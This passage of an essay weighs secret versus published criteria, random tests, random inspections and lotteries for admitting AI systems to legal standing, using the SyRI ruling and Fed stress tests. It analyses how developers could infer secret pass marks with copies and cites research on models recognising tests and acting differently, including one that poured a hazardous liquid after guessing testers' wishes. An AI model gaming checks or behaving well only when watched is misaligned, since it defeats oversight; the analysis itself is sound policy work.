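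Secrecy therefore harms an authority that is still finding out which criteria work, as a new admitting authority would be for years. It could avoid the exact situation in the model by never disclosing its old criteria, but candidates would then have to infer them from results, and the authority would again be unable to predict their guesses.

### How results and reasons wear secrecy away

Secrecy also works only if it lasts. Hardt and colleagues, whom Ghalme and colleagues quote, warned that information about a rule may leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. For example, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company.

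An AI developer can do this much faster than a group of borrowers, because it can submit copies of one system. Suppose there are 1,000 possible pass marks and the developer can tune a copy to get any score it wants. The first copy aims at 500. If it fails, the mark is higher and the next copy aims at 750. If it passes, the mark is 500 or lower and the next copy aims at 250. Each result rules out half of the remaining marks, so ten applications can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, which is enough to find the secret mark even if the panel reveals only "pass" or "fail". Copies that pass during the search also gain legal standing.

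The authority could slow this down by charging a fee, limiting the number of applications or treating near-copies as one candidate. Chance variation in scores would also force the developer to repeat some steps. But making the scale finer would barely help, because a scale ten times as fine would require only four more applications.

Test items are much harder to infer from results. If a panel chooses 100 contracts from a stock of 10,000, a developer would need more than 800 pass-or-fail results to identify the selection. But the developer doesn't need to infer the items if its system can report what happened during the test. The panel could prevent this by running the system on its own computers and keeping the records, but that is difficult for contracts that last a year and involve outside customers.

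Capable systems may also look for the scoring rule themselves. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents involved in a July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked.

A partial leak can mislead an authority more than publication would. In the earlier calculation, 200 of 1,000 candidates were trustworthy and 190 of them passed, while 10 per cent of the untrustworthy ones passed a secret test and 90 per cent passed a published one. Suppose the secret test leaks to the developers of a quarter of the untrustworthy candidates. Then 180 of those 200 untrustworthy candidates pass, along with 60 of the other 600. The probability that a system that passes is trustworthy falls from 0.70 to 190/430, or about 0.44. An authority that doesn't know about the leak still believes the figure is 0.70, whereas one that had published its test would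 know that a pass was weak evidence.

Giving reasons for a refusal reveals more than giving the result alone. If the panel tells a candidate that it scored 640 and needed 700, one application reveals a threshold that would otherwise take ten to find. If the panel explains that the candidate failed contract 37 by taking a better offer, it reveals a test item and much about the indicator. A duty to give reasons, like the one in the Swiss naturalisation ruling, therefore conflicts with secrecy, because the more useful a reason is for an appeal, the more useful it generally is to the next developer who wants to game the test.

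The conflict is less severe if the panel never reuses what it reveals. It can describe contract 37 in full after retiring it, but it can't retire every indicator it reveals, because there are limited ways to measure whether a system keeps its commitments.

### The Dutch court and SyRI

Governments have defended secret criteria for judging people by arguing that people could game published ones. SyRI ("System Risk Indication") was a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It linked personal data from different public bodies and used a risk model to produce reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The statute authorising it was public, but the risk model and its indicators were secret.

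Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged SyRI. The government told the District Court of The Hague that it kept the model and the indicators secret because people could adjust their conduct if they knew them. It did not give the court enough information to check how the system worked either. The two sides disagreed even about whether SyRI only compared data in a simple way or built profiles of people by searching for patterns, and the judges could not tell who was right.

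On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. People did not automatically learn that SyRI had produced a report on them. The government had used the system only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. The court saw a risk of discrimination in this and could not determine whether the safeguards were adequate. The government did not appeal.

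Secrecy weakened the government's case, because the government had to show that the system was proportionate but had withheld the evidence that might have shown this. The government could have kept the indicators from the public and still let the judges examine them.

The ruling does not establish that every indicator must be public. The judges considered the secrecy together with the large amount of data that SyRI could use and the lack of notice to the people concerned. They were also protecting people's existing right to private life, which an AI candidate doesn't have. The case also produced no evidence of how much gaming would have resulted from disclosure, because the government did not have to measure the danger it asserted.

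### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The other case concerns large American banks, which have more money and better lawyers than people who receive benefits. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether these banks could keep lending in a severe recession. It invents a recession and uses a set of 21 models to estimate how each bank's capital, its cushion against losses, would change. Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold.

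For years the Fed kept part of its bank stress test secret. It published the hypothetical recession by mid-February, after the date of the balance sheets it would test, so banks couldn't rearrange them to suit the scenario. It published outlines of its models and lists of their main variables, but not the full models.

In December 2024 five business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio over how it conducts stress tests. According to the Chamber's summary, *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the groups claimed that the Fed had broken the law that requires agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments. The Fed had promised changes, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, the groups faced a January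 deadline and wanted to keep their right to sue in case the changes fell short.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which its Board approved that October, proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients, and to let the public comment on each year's scenario and on any material change to the models. The Fed expected this to make the tests more accountable, attract useful criticism and help banks plan. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Fed staff members Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) warned in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* that banks might all come to rely on the same models, and that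 consultation could delay changes while risks built up in areas the models treated mildly.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, opposed the plan. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He argues that the Fed already publishes a great deal and that a test of resilience should include conditions a bank can't fully foresee, because a financial crisis includes them too.

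His main example of gaming is the "macro hedge", a contract that pays out in a deep recession. In the late 2010s some banks bought short-term macro hedges, which were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they offered little real protection because they would have become too expensive to renew once an actual downturn began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

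The example supports Barr's claim that banks will game a test when they can. It also shows that partial secrecy did not stop them. The banks didn't need the coefficients, because they knew that the Fed would test them against a deep recession. Supervisors stopped the macro hedges by looking at what the banks were doing.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds that the Fed can't take back a published model, at least until the model changes substantially. He thinks the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to disclose before disclosing anything. He also notes that the Fed admitted in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. This is a fair criticism, though he doesn't give an estimate in his own case for secrecy either.

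On 4 February 2026 the Board finalized that year's scenario, which was much like the one it had proposed in October. The Federal Reserve (2026) also announced that it would leave the banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Bowman said this would let it correct any deficiencies in the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. He had predicted that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and he regarded the freeze as proof, because requirements would now rest on out-of-date results. In the results the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, all 32 banks stayed above the minimum capital requirement, but the results did not affect how much capital they had to hold.

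The Board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the dissenting vote. The final rules are largely those proposed in 2025, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results, and it expects the reforms together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. No court ruling forced the change. A judge had put the lawsuit on hold, and in October 2025 both sides asked to extend the pause, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025).

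The first test using models that have been through public comment is due in 2027, so nobody knows yet how much gaming will follow. If results improve that year, outsiders will have trouble telling whether banks became stronger, gamed the test or faced gentler models, because the Fed changed the models as well as publishing them. Barr calculated that the Fed's proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to another model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

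As an alternative to publishing the models, Barr suggests no longer using the test to set capital requirements. Ordinary public rules would instead set higher requirements to make up the difference, and the Fed could keep using secret models to look for weaknesses. He believes this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models.

An admitting authority could borrow part of this idea by using secret tests to choose which candidates to examine more closely, or to monitor systems it has already admitted, while basing the legal decision on published criteria. But if failing the secret test always led to refusal in practice, the separation would be a formality. A mistaken recognition of personhood would also be hard to reverse, whereas the Fed supervises the same banks every year and can raise a requirement that was too low.

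### What secrecy costs in legitimacy

Secret criteria give people fewer reasons to accept a decision they dislike. A secret standard or indicator removes guidance, weakens appeals, hides bias and raises the risk that insiders will capture the authority. A secret threshold mostly weakens appeals and makes bias harder to detect. Secret test items reduce guidance the least.

Secret criteria deprive developers, and firms that deal with admitted systems, of guidance. Defenders of secrecy can answer that publishing the standard, while keeping the tests for it secret, would meet much of this need. A developer can build a dependable system without knowing how the panel measures dependability, and one that insists on knowing may be planning to do no more than the measure requires. This answer is stronger when the criterion is sentience, since a system doesn't need guidance to feel pain. But it fails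 if the standard is secret too, and even a published standard as broad as "keeps its commitments" may not be worth an honest developer's investment if the developer can't tell how much reliability is enough.

A candidate's lawyer who doesn't know the rule can't argue on appeal that the panel misapplied it. Defenders of secret criteria can point to procedures in which someone else sees the secret material. In some British immigration and terrorism cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates examine secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. But once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with that person, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must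 still be told enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions.

A special advocate for an AI candidate would need machine learning experts, and most of them work for companies that submit candidates or compete with those that do. The procedure would still be much better than the one in the SyRI case, where even the judges couldn't examine the model. It would be best at catching clear errors, such as a wrongly recorded score. It would be less good at catching an indicator that measures the wrong thing, because that kind of flaw tends to be found only when many people with different knowledge examine the indicator.

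**Bias.** A panel may favour one company's systems, or systems with a familiar design, without intending to. If the authority publishes its results, outsiders can sometimes detect this without seeing the criteria. In the Emmen case, a court inferred discrimination from the pattern of votes. But results reveal bias only when there are enough of them or the pattern is extreme. Suppose ten conventional systems and ten unusual ones apply, and six of the first group pass but only two of the second. If design makes no difference to which eight pass, chance alone will produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six, so no court should infer bias from it. With published criteria, a single refusal might be enough for a critic to show that the contracts assume a conventional design.

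Secret criteria can make the authority easier for AI developers to capture, because the people who write them become valuable to developers. An official who leaves to join an AI company takes knowledge of the criteria along, and the company's rivals may never find out. Officials can also favour an applicant more easily when nobody outside the authority can compare its decision with the criteria. The authority could record who has seen the criteria and make staff wait before joining a developer, but it would have trouble proving that someone had told a developer a pass mark from memory.

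Defenders of secrecy have a strong reply, because publication exposes an authority to another kind of capture. Barr expects banks to object to every part of a model that raises their capital requirements and to keep quiet about parts that underestimate risk. If the Fed responds to such comments year after year, the requirements will only go down. AI developers would have the same motive to complain about hard contracts and ignore easy ones, and few people would have the time or money to argue the other side. Secret criteria would protect the authority from that pressure, at least from companies without inside information. But outsiders can see each concession in a published model and who asked for it, while a favour under secret criteria may leave no public trace.

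## Randomised tests and admission by lot

Secret criteria leak through results, the reasons given for decisions, and staff. An authority that chooses part of its test at random can publish all its rules and still keep candidates from predicting that part, because even the officials don't know the result before the draw and so can't leak it.

A panel can use chance to decide which test items a candidate faces, when to observe its conduct, or whether to admit it. Admission by lot needs a much stronger defence than the other two uses, because it determines who holds rights, while they change only the evidence the panel sees.

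### Questions from a published bank

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides naturalisation applications, publishes every question in its civics test along with the answers. According to USCIS's *2025 Civics Test 128 Questions and Answers* (2025), an officer asks up to 20 of the 128 questions aloud, and the applicant must answer 12 correctly. In the previous version, officers asked 10 of 100 questions, and applicants had to answer 6 correctly. Under a USCIS policy alert, the new version applies to people who file on or after 20 October 2025, and officers must stop once an applicant has given 12 right or 9 wrong answers. Kang (2026) reported in *U.S. Citizenship Test Changes Could Raise Bar* that, as of September 2026, more changes were on the way.

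The Center for Immigration Studies' *USCIS Updates the Naturalization Civics Test — Again* quotes an official notice that the questions will be "randomly selected for each individual test". The draw makes applicants study much more than they would if USCIS announced the 20 questions in advance, when learning 12 answers would be enough to pass. If applicants get every question they have learned right and all the others wrong, someone who has learned half the question bank passes about 23 per cent of the time, and someone who has learned three quarters of it (96 answers) passes about 97 per cent. A cautious applicant will therefore learn at least 96 answers.

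A random draw also denies officials the choice of question that Louisiana's registrars abused, although the officer still judges the answers.

The draw encourages broad study because people learn slowly and forget. A language model can easily store all 128 answers, or 128,000, so a random draw from a published bank does little to stop it memorising the test. The authority could instead publish a recipe for generating items. If a contract has ten features, such as its length and the size of the rival offer, and each feature has ten possible values, the recipe yields ten billion contracts, too many for any developer to prepare an answer for each. But a system could still learn to recognise contracts from the recipe, and keep those while breaking others.

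Random items also add luck. In the illustrative contract test, a candidate must keep at least 95 of 100 contracts. A system that keeps 95 per cent of all such contracts would pass on about 62 per cent of draws, and one that keeps 90 per cent would pass on about 6 per cent. But if a developer submits ten copies of the weaker system and each gets a new draw, at least one copy passes about 45 per cent of the time. Setting 1,000 contracts with a pass mark of 950 would practically rule out the weaker system. A system that keeps exactly 95 per cent would still have only about an even chance, however many contracts the panel set.

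### When to announce what the test will cover

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asks when examiners should tell students what will be on a test. He compares examiners to police who can watch only part of a long road. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their positions secret, each driver weighs the pleasure of speeding against the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol. If this expected fine outweighs the pleasure, drivers slow down everywhere. If it doesn't, they speed everywhere, and the police would have done better to announce their positions so that at least those stretches were safe.

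Lazear concludes that examiners should announce what a test will cover to students who find learning hard, because they would otherwise give up, but not to students who learn easily. An admission test would work the same way. Suppose there are ten kinds of commitment, the panel has time to test two, and each one the system fails costs the developer 100. If the panel picks the two at random, each kind has a 20 per cent chance of being tested, so neglecting it costs the developer 20 on average. A developer that can make its system reliable in one kind for 15 will do so for all ten. A developer that would have to spend 30 on each kind won't do so for any, but it would have done so for two if the panel had announced them.

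AI developers probably resemble the students who learn easily, which favours a random draw over an announcement. But Lazear's argument assumes that students who prepare for a topic end up knowing it. If training only teaches a system to pass tests of the ten kinds, a developer that can train its system easily will game all ten, and the authority will gain nothing from the draw.

### Uncertain weights

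Ederer, Holden and Meyer study a similar device in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the employer announces how much each task counts towards pay, the worker can concentrate on whatever pays best for the least effort. If the employer instead keeps the worker uncertain about which task will count for more, a worker who dislikes risk puts more balanced effort into both, as a form of insurance. However, the worker then bears more risk for the same total effort. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that uncertainty is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, the worker only slightly prefers one of them, and the worker strongly dislikes risk.

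This might carry over to the admission of AI systems. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between performing contracts and treating customers well, and each unit earns a point. After the developer has finished, the authority tosses a coin to decide which score gets a weight of 0.9 and which gets 0.1. If the developer has put everything into contracts, its weighted score is 90 or 10, which averages 50. If it has split its effort evenly, its score is 50 either way. A large company with hundreds of candidates can tolerate the variation, so if contracts are even slightly easier to train for, it will neglect customers entirely.

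That reasoning fits a graduated scheme in which a higher score brings more rights. With a single pass mark, the level of the mark matters more than the developer's attitude to risk. At 50, an even split passes every time and a one-sided strategy passes half the time, so every developer prefers the even split. At 60, the even split always fails, no other division passes under both possible weightings, and the best strategy is to put everything into one score. An authority that combined uncertain weights with a high pass mark would therefore encourage developers to gamble on one score.

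Unlike a secret indicator, this method requires very little secrecy. The authority can publish both sets of weights and the fact that it will choose between them by coin toss.

### How often to inspect

An authority could also observe conduct at random moments, either before admission or as a condition of keeping legal standing. Suppose that a system gains *G* by breaking a commitment undetected and loses *L* if an inspector catches it. The authority inspects each occasion with probability *p*, and an inspection always exposes misconduct. Breaking a commitment then brings an average gain of

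(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This falls to zero when

*p* = *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 9, *p* is 0.1, so inspecting one occasion in ten is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The authority can publish this rate without weakening the deterrent, and it should, because a system that underestimates the rate will not be deterred. Only the choice of occasions has to stay unpredictable. If the authority inspected every tenth contract, the rate would still be 0.1, but a system could work out which contracts would be inspected and behave well only on those.

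Random inspection works best against small, repeated misconduct. If a system would gain 1,000 from a single betrayal and the loss is still 9, the authority would have to inspect more than 99 per cent of occasions. It could increase *L* by making admission revocable or by requiring a bond, but a system that expects to escape with the money may not care about either. Inspections that successfully deter misconduct also find none, so a legislature may decide they are a waste of money and cut their funding. Fixing the inspection rate in a statute would help prevent this.

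The formula assumes that the system can't tell an inspection from ordinary work. Suppose that it recognises a share *d* of inspections, behaves well in those, and never mistakes ordinary work for an inspection. When an occasion looks ordinary to it, the chance of an inspection is no longer *p*. It is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). To keep that chance at the level that deters, which is *t* = *G*/(*G* + *L*), the authority has to inspect at a rate of

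*p* = *t*/(1 − *d*(1 − *t*)).

When *t* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, *p* is about 0.53, so if a system spots nine inspections out of ten, the authority must inspect more than half of everything the system does.

### What a clean record shows

Inspections also produce evidence about how often a system fails. If it breaks a share *r* of its commitments, the probability that *n* random checks find no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small *r*, the result is close to

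*r* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean checks, the authority can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Checks that the system recognises tell the authority nothing about its conduct elsewhere. If it recognises a share *d* of them and behaves well in those, only *n*(1 − *d*) are informative, and the bound becomes

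*r* = 3/(*n*(1 − *d*)).

With 3,000 clean checks and *d* at 0.9, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A system that handles 10,000 contracts a year could then break 100 of them instead of 10 with the same clean record. If it recognises every check, the record sets no limit on how many it could break.

The same arithmetic applies to audits of AI agents. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses the formula with a stricter confidence level of 99 per cent, which requires 459 episodes without an event to establish that it happens at most 1 per cent of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests agents on office tasks such as closing a case or correcting a contract price. On many tasks, the agent did no damage in eight runs, but its true rate of damage could still have been as high as 36.9 per cent. After 16 runs without damage, the upper limit was still 20.6 per cent. On one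 task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who stopped after eight runs would have seen no damage about a third of the time.

Serious unreliability is much easier to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an organisation's staff still understand the research that AI systems do for them. If a quarter of such audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. For lower failure rates, auditors would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit, but would still choose some audits at random so that trends are meaningful. An admitting authority would also need both kinds of check. Following up customer complaints would find more broken contracts per inspection, but only the random checks would support a bound like 3/*n*.

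### Recognising a test and acting on it

The size of *d* depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

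These scores can be roughly converted to values of *d*. Suppose a model's ratings of tests and of real use form two bell curves of equal width. A model with a score of 0.89 that mistakes one real conversation in ten for a test would then recognise about two thirds of the tests. If it behaved well in every test it recognised, 3,000 clean checks would put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate, rather than 0.1 per cent.

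That conversion assumes that a model which can recognise a test will do so unprompted and then change its behaviour. Li and colleagues didn't measure either. They asked each model directly, and regard the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it.

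There is fairly strong evidence that evaluation awareness consists of separate abilities in open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 of these models on six measures related to evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. The models that were best at recognising tests were the least likely to change their response to a harmful request when the experimenters reworded its context. If this held for candidates for legal standing in general, those best at recognising a test would not be the most likely to cheat on it.

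In the same experiments, models complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests on average. The rate was 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and lower still, at 12.2 per cent, when the prompt presented the situation as real. This complicates the idea that models simply behave better when they think someone is watching. Much of their apparent recognition of tests was also superficial. The best model scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model scored above 0.622 once Nayan and colleagues had separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, for instance by putting real requests in the layout of a benchmark.

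A panel can't estimate *d* by counting how often a system mentions a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that internal activity at some layers distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. Whether a particular prompt registered internally as a test also barely predicted whether the model would mention one.

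Even a model that says it suspects a test may not act on that suspicion, or may act on it in an unexpected way. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. Where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-exchange episodes, but in only 6 per cent of episodes in which they kept controlling the robot and seeing the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. In one episode, however, a model reasoned that the correct response to a test might be to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

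For the bound on failures, *d* should therefore count only the checks in which a system behaves better because it recognises them as checks. A system that recognises two thirds of checks but changes its conduct in a tenth of those has a *d* of about 0.07, which hardly affects the bound. But the models in these studies had little to gain from good behaviour. A candidate for legal standing might have a great deal to gain, so it could adapt in a much larger share of the checks it recognises.

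Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any method that relies on behaviour. He found no sign that it had distorted his own results, but couldn't exclude it. His experiments also show a simpler weakness in behavioural tests. He trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked normal if it could reason before answering. When he switched the reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. An authority that tests a system at random times but always in its default settings could miss this shift, so it should choose the settings at random too.

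In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to test for dangerous tendencies. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it believed it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. According to the summary Apollo endorsed, its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

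Apollo could decline because Anthropic was free to release the model anyway. If an admitting authority declined to decide, the candidate would be in the same position as if it had been refused. On the recognition view, a person might then remain property because it was good at spotting tests, even though that skill is hardly evidence that it isn't a person.

The authority can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to inspect after the conduct has taken place, as tax offices do when they select filed returns for audit. If the panel picks at random from contracts that a system has already performed for real customers, the system had no test to recognise at the time. However, the panel can find only the failures that appear in the records. If the records show only half of all broken commitments, 3,000 clean audits put an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate, instead of 0.1. The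 method also requires a system already in use and customers who accept that an inspector may read their dealings with it, and it detects failures only after they have harmed real customers.

### Admission by lot

Legal systems have long used lotteries. *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor* (2015), by the law professors Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, examines the practice. The United States has drawn lots for jury service, conscription and a class of immigrant visas. Courts are much less willing to decide cases this way. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a defendant would spend 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state later barred him from judicial office.

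The legal theorist Neil Duxbury argues in *Random Justice* (1999) that lawyers underrate lotteries because they care so much about the process of reasoning. When the law gives no clear answer, reasoning can take a long time and still produce reasons that are easy to dispute. Drawing lots may then be quicker and more impartial. Peter Stone, a political theorist, adds in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery keeps reasons out of a decision. This is useful when officials have no good reasons left for preferring one person to another but might still act on bad ones, such as prejudice or bribes.

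Both arguments are strongest for candidates that the panel can't tell apart. A system that performed 95 contracts may be no more reliable than one that performed 94, and by holding a lottery among candidates close to the pass mark, the panel would at least acknowledge this. A lottery would also give a captured official fewer opportunities to grant favours.

But a lottery can't make the panel more accurate about any single candidate. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a candidate qualifies. If it admits the candidate, it will be wrong with a probability of 30 per cent. If it draws lots with a 70 per cent chance of admission, it will be wrong with a probability of

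0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

When wrong admissions are worse than wrong refusals, the panel should require a higher probability that a system qualifies before admitting it, but drawing lots still won't reduce the expected harm from the panel's mistakes. Admission by lot needs some other justification, such as fairness or less gaming.

A lottery can reduce gaming because it removes the sharp cutoff that makes a few extra points so valuable. In the earlier example, the published mark is 80, admission is worth 100 and each faked point costs 5, so candidates with honest scores between 60 and 80 gain by faking the points they lack. Suppose the authority instead publishes a lottery in which the chance of admission is zero at a score of 60 and rises by 5 percentage points with each extra point, reaching 100% at 80. An extra point is then worth 5 and costs 5 to fake, so nobody gains by faking one.

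| Honest score | With a pass mark of 80 | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Refused | Refused |
| 65 | Spends 75 and gets in, for a net gain of 25 | 25 per cent chance, worth 25 |
| 70 | Spends 50 and gets in, for a net gain of 50 | 50 per cent chance, worth 50 |
| 75 | Spends 25 and gets in, for a net gain of 75 | 75 per cent chance, worth 75 |
| 85 | Gets in, for a net gain of 100 | Gets in, for a net gain of 100 |

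Each candidate does equally well on average under either rule. Under the pass mark, candidates waste effort on gaming, but every decision is correct. The lottery removes that waste but refuses a quarter of the qualified candidates, if their honest scores are spread evenly between 60 and 100. A system that refuses to inflate its score, however, does better under the lottery. With an honest score of 70, it always fails under the pass mark but has an even chance under the lottery.

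The lottery fails just as the pass mark does when faking is easy. If each faked point takes 0.5 units of effort, every candidate will fake its way to 80 and certain admission. The lottery is also vulnerable to copies. If five copies of a system each have an even chance in separate draws, the chance that at least one gets in is 97 per cent, so the authority would have to give all copies of a system a single draw.

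### An equal chance and unequal treatment

Two candidates with honest scores of 70 have the same chance under the lottery. If only one is admitted, it can own property and sue its developer, while the other may still be deleted by the developer. The authority has treated them equally if equality means having the same chance, but not if it means getting the same result.

Many legal systems punish murder more severely than an attempt that failed by luck, even if the culprits are equally wicked. In *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis compared this to a lottery in which equally guilty people face the same risk of a severe penalty. They are treated equally in that sense, but Lewis was not sure that this made the practice just.

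A lottery is a good way to allocate something scarce. If a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it, drawing lots respects both claims. Legal standing isn't scarce, since admitting one candidate doesn't use up a place that another needs. If the authority has only enough staff to examine 50 candidates a year, it should draw lots to set the order of examination, not to decide admission, so that every candidate gets its turn. Candidates drawn later would have to wait, and the law could forbid developers to delete them in the meantime.

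On the grant view, admission by lot also has a scientific justification. A legislature that wants to know whether legal standing makes AI systems more dependable could admit half of the qualifying candidates at random for a trial period and compare the two groups. Any large difference would probably be due to legal standing, because chance alone decided who received it. The legislature could admit the rest later.

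The recognition view leaves hardly any room for a lottery among candidates that the panel believes qualify. If they are already persons, a lottery leaves some of them as property for no reason to do with them. No court would toss a coin to decide whether a resident with good evidence of citizenship was a citizen. The strongest remaining case for a lottery is when the panel is completely undecided about a candidate, but the law can instead specify which mistake to risk in all such cases.

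### Whether publishing the odds is enough

An authority that publishes its odds satisfies much of the demand for publicity. Developers know how much each improvement raises a system's chance of admission, firms know what an admitted system had to do, and citizens can object to the scheme before anyone enters it. Because the rule is general and set in advance, officials can't bend it against an applicant they dislike, which answers part of Gowder's worry about people being at an official's mercy.

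Outsiders must also be able to check the draw. In the American draft lottery of 1969, officials drew birth dates from a badly mixed container, and men born late in the year tended to get earlier call-up numbers. An admitting authority could publish a numbered list of entries and then calculate the selection from the result of a later public event it doesn't control, such as a national lottery. Anyone could then repeat the calculation. The same procedure would work for drawing test items or choosing which contracts to audit.

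Published odds do not meet the duty to give reasons. Anyone can verify the statement "Your score gave you an even chance, and you lost the draw", but the loser can dispute only the score and the draw, and the statement doesn't explain why another candidate with the same score got in. The Swiss Federal Court required reasons for refusing citizenship so that applicants could challenge discrimination, but an honest lottery can't discriminate between its entrants. Still, a court that regards admission as a decision about an individual's legal status would probably want a reason specific to that individual. Random items and random inspections don't face this objection, because a candidate that fails them can learn exactly which commitment it broke.

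## Criteria that change over time

An authority that publishes its criteria will come under pressure to change them as developers learn to game them, models improve, and researchers find mistakes in them. Changing the criteria can undo the gaming, but the years a candidate has spent meeting the old ones may no longer count.

How much it loses depends on which layer changes. In the example test of promise-keeping, the authority could replace the bookkeeping contracts with equally hard contracts for stock control. It could raise the pass mark from 95 contracts in 100 to 99. Or it could require a candidate to be sentient as well as keep its commitments.

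The case for change is strongest for the contracts. A system that keeps its promises loses nothing when the contracts change, but a system trained to recognise bookkeeping contracts has to start again. Suppose practising for one kind of contract takes 40 units of effort and admission is worth 100 units. If the panel sets three new kinds in turn, and each needs its own practice, gaming the criteria takes 120 units, which is more than admission is worth.

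A higher pass mark also shuts out reliable systems. A system that keeps 97 per cent of its commitments has about a 92 per cent chance of passing if the mark is 95 per cent, but only a 19 per cent chance if it is 99. The authority may still have a good reason to raise the mark, because failures add up when a system makes many contracts. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, a system with 1,000 contracts a year breaks 50 of them, and one with a million breaks 50,000. This concern is sensible on the grant view but weak on the recognition view, because a surgeon is no less a person than a bookkeeper even though her mistakes do more harm, and the law deals with that danger by licensing surgeons.

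The case for change is weakest for the standard. On the recognition view, the standard describes what makes something a person, which doesn't change when a legislature amends a statute. The only good reason to change the standard is that the authority got it wrong, which would also put its earlier admissions and refusals in doubt. Research on consciousness might well reveal such a mistake, so the authority needs some way to correct the standard, but it should rarely have to do so.

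### How quickly AI tests wear out

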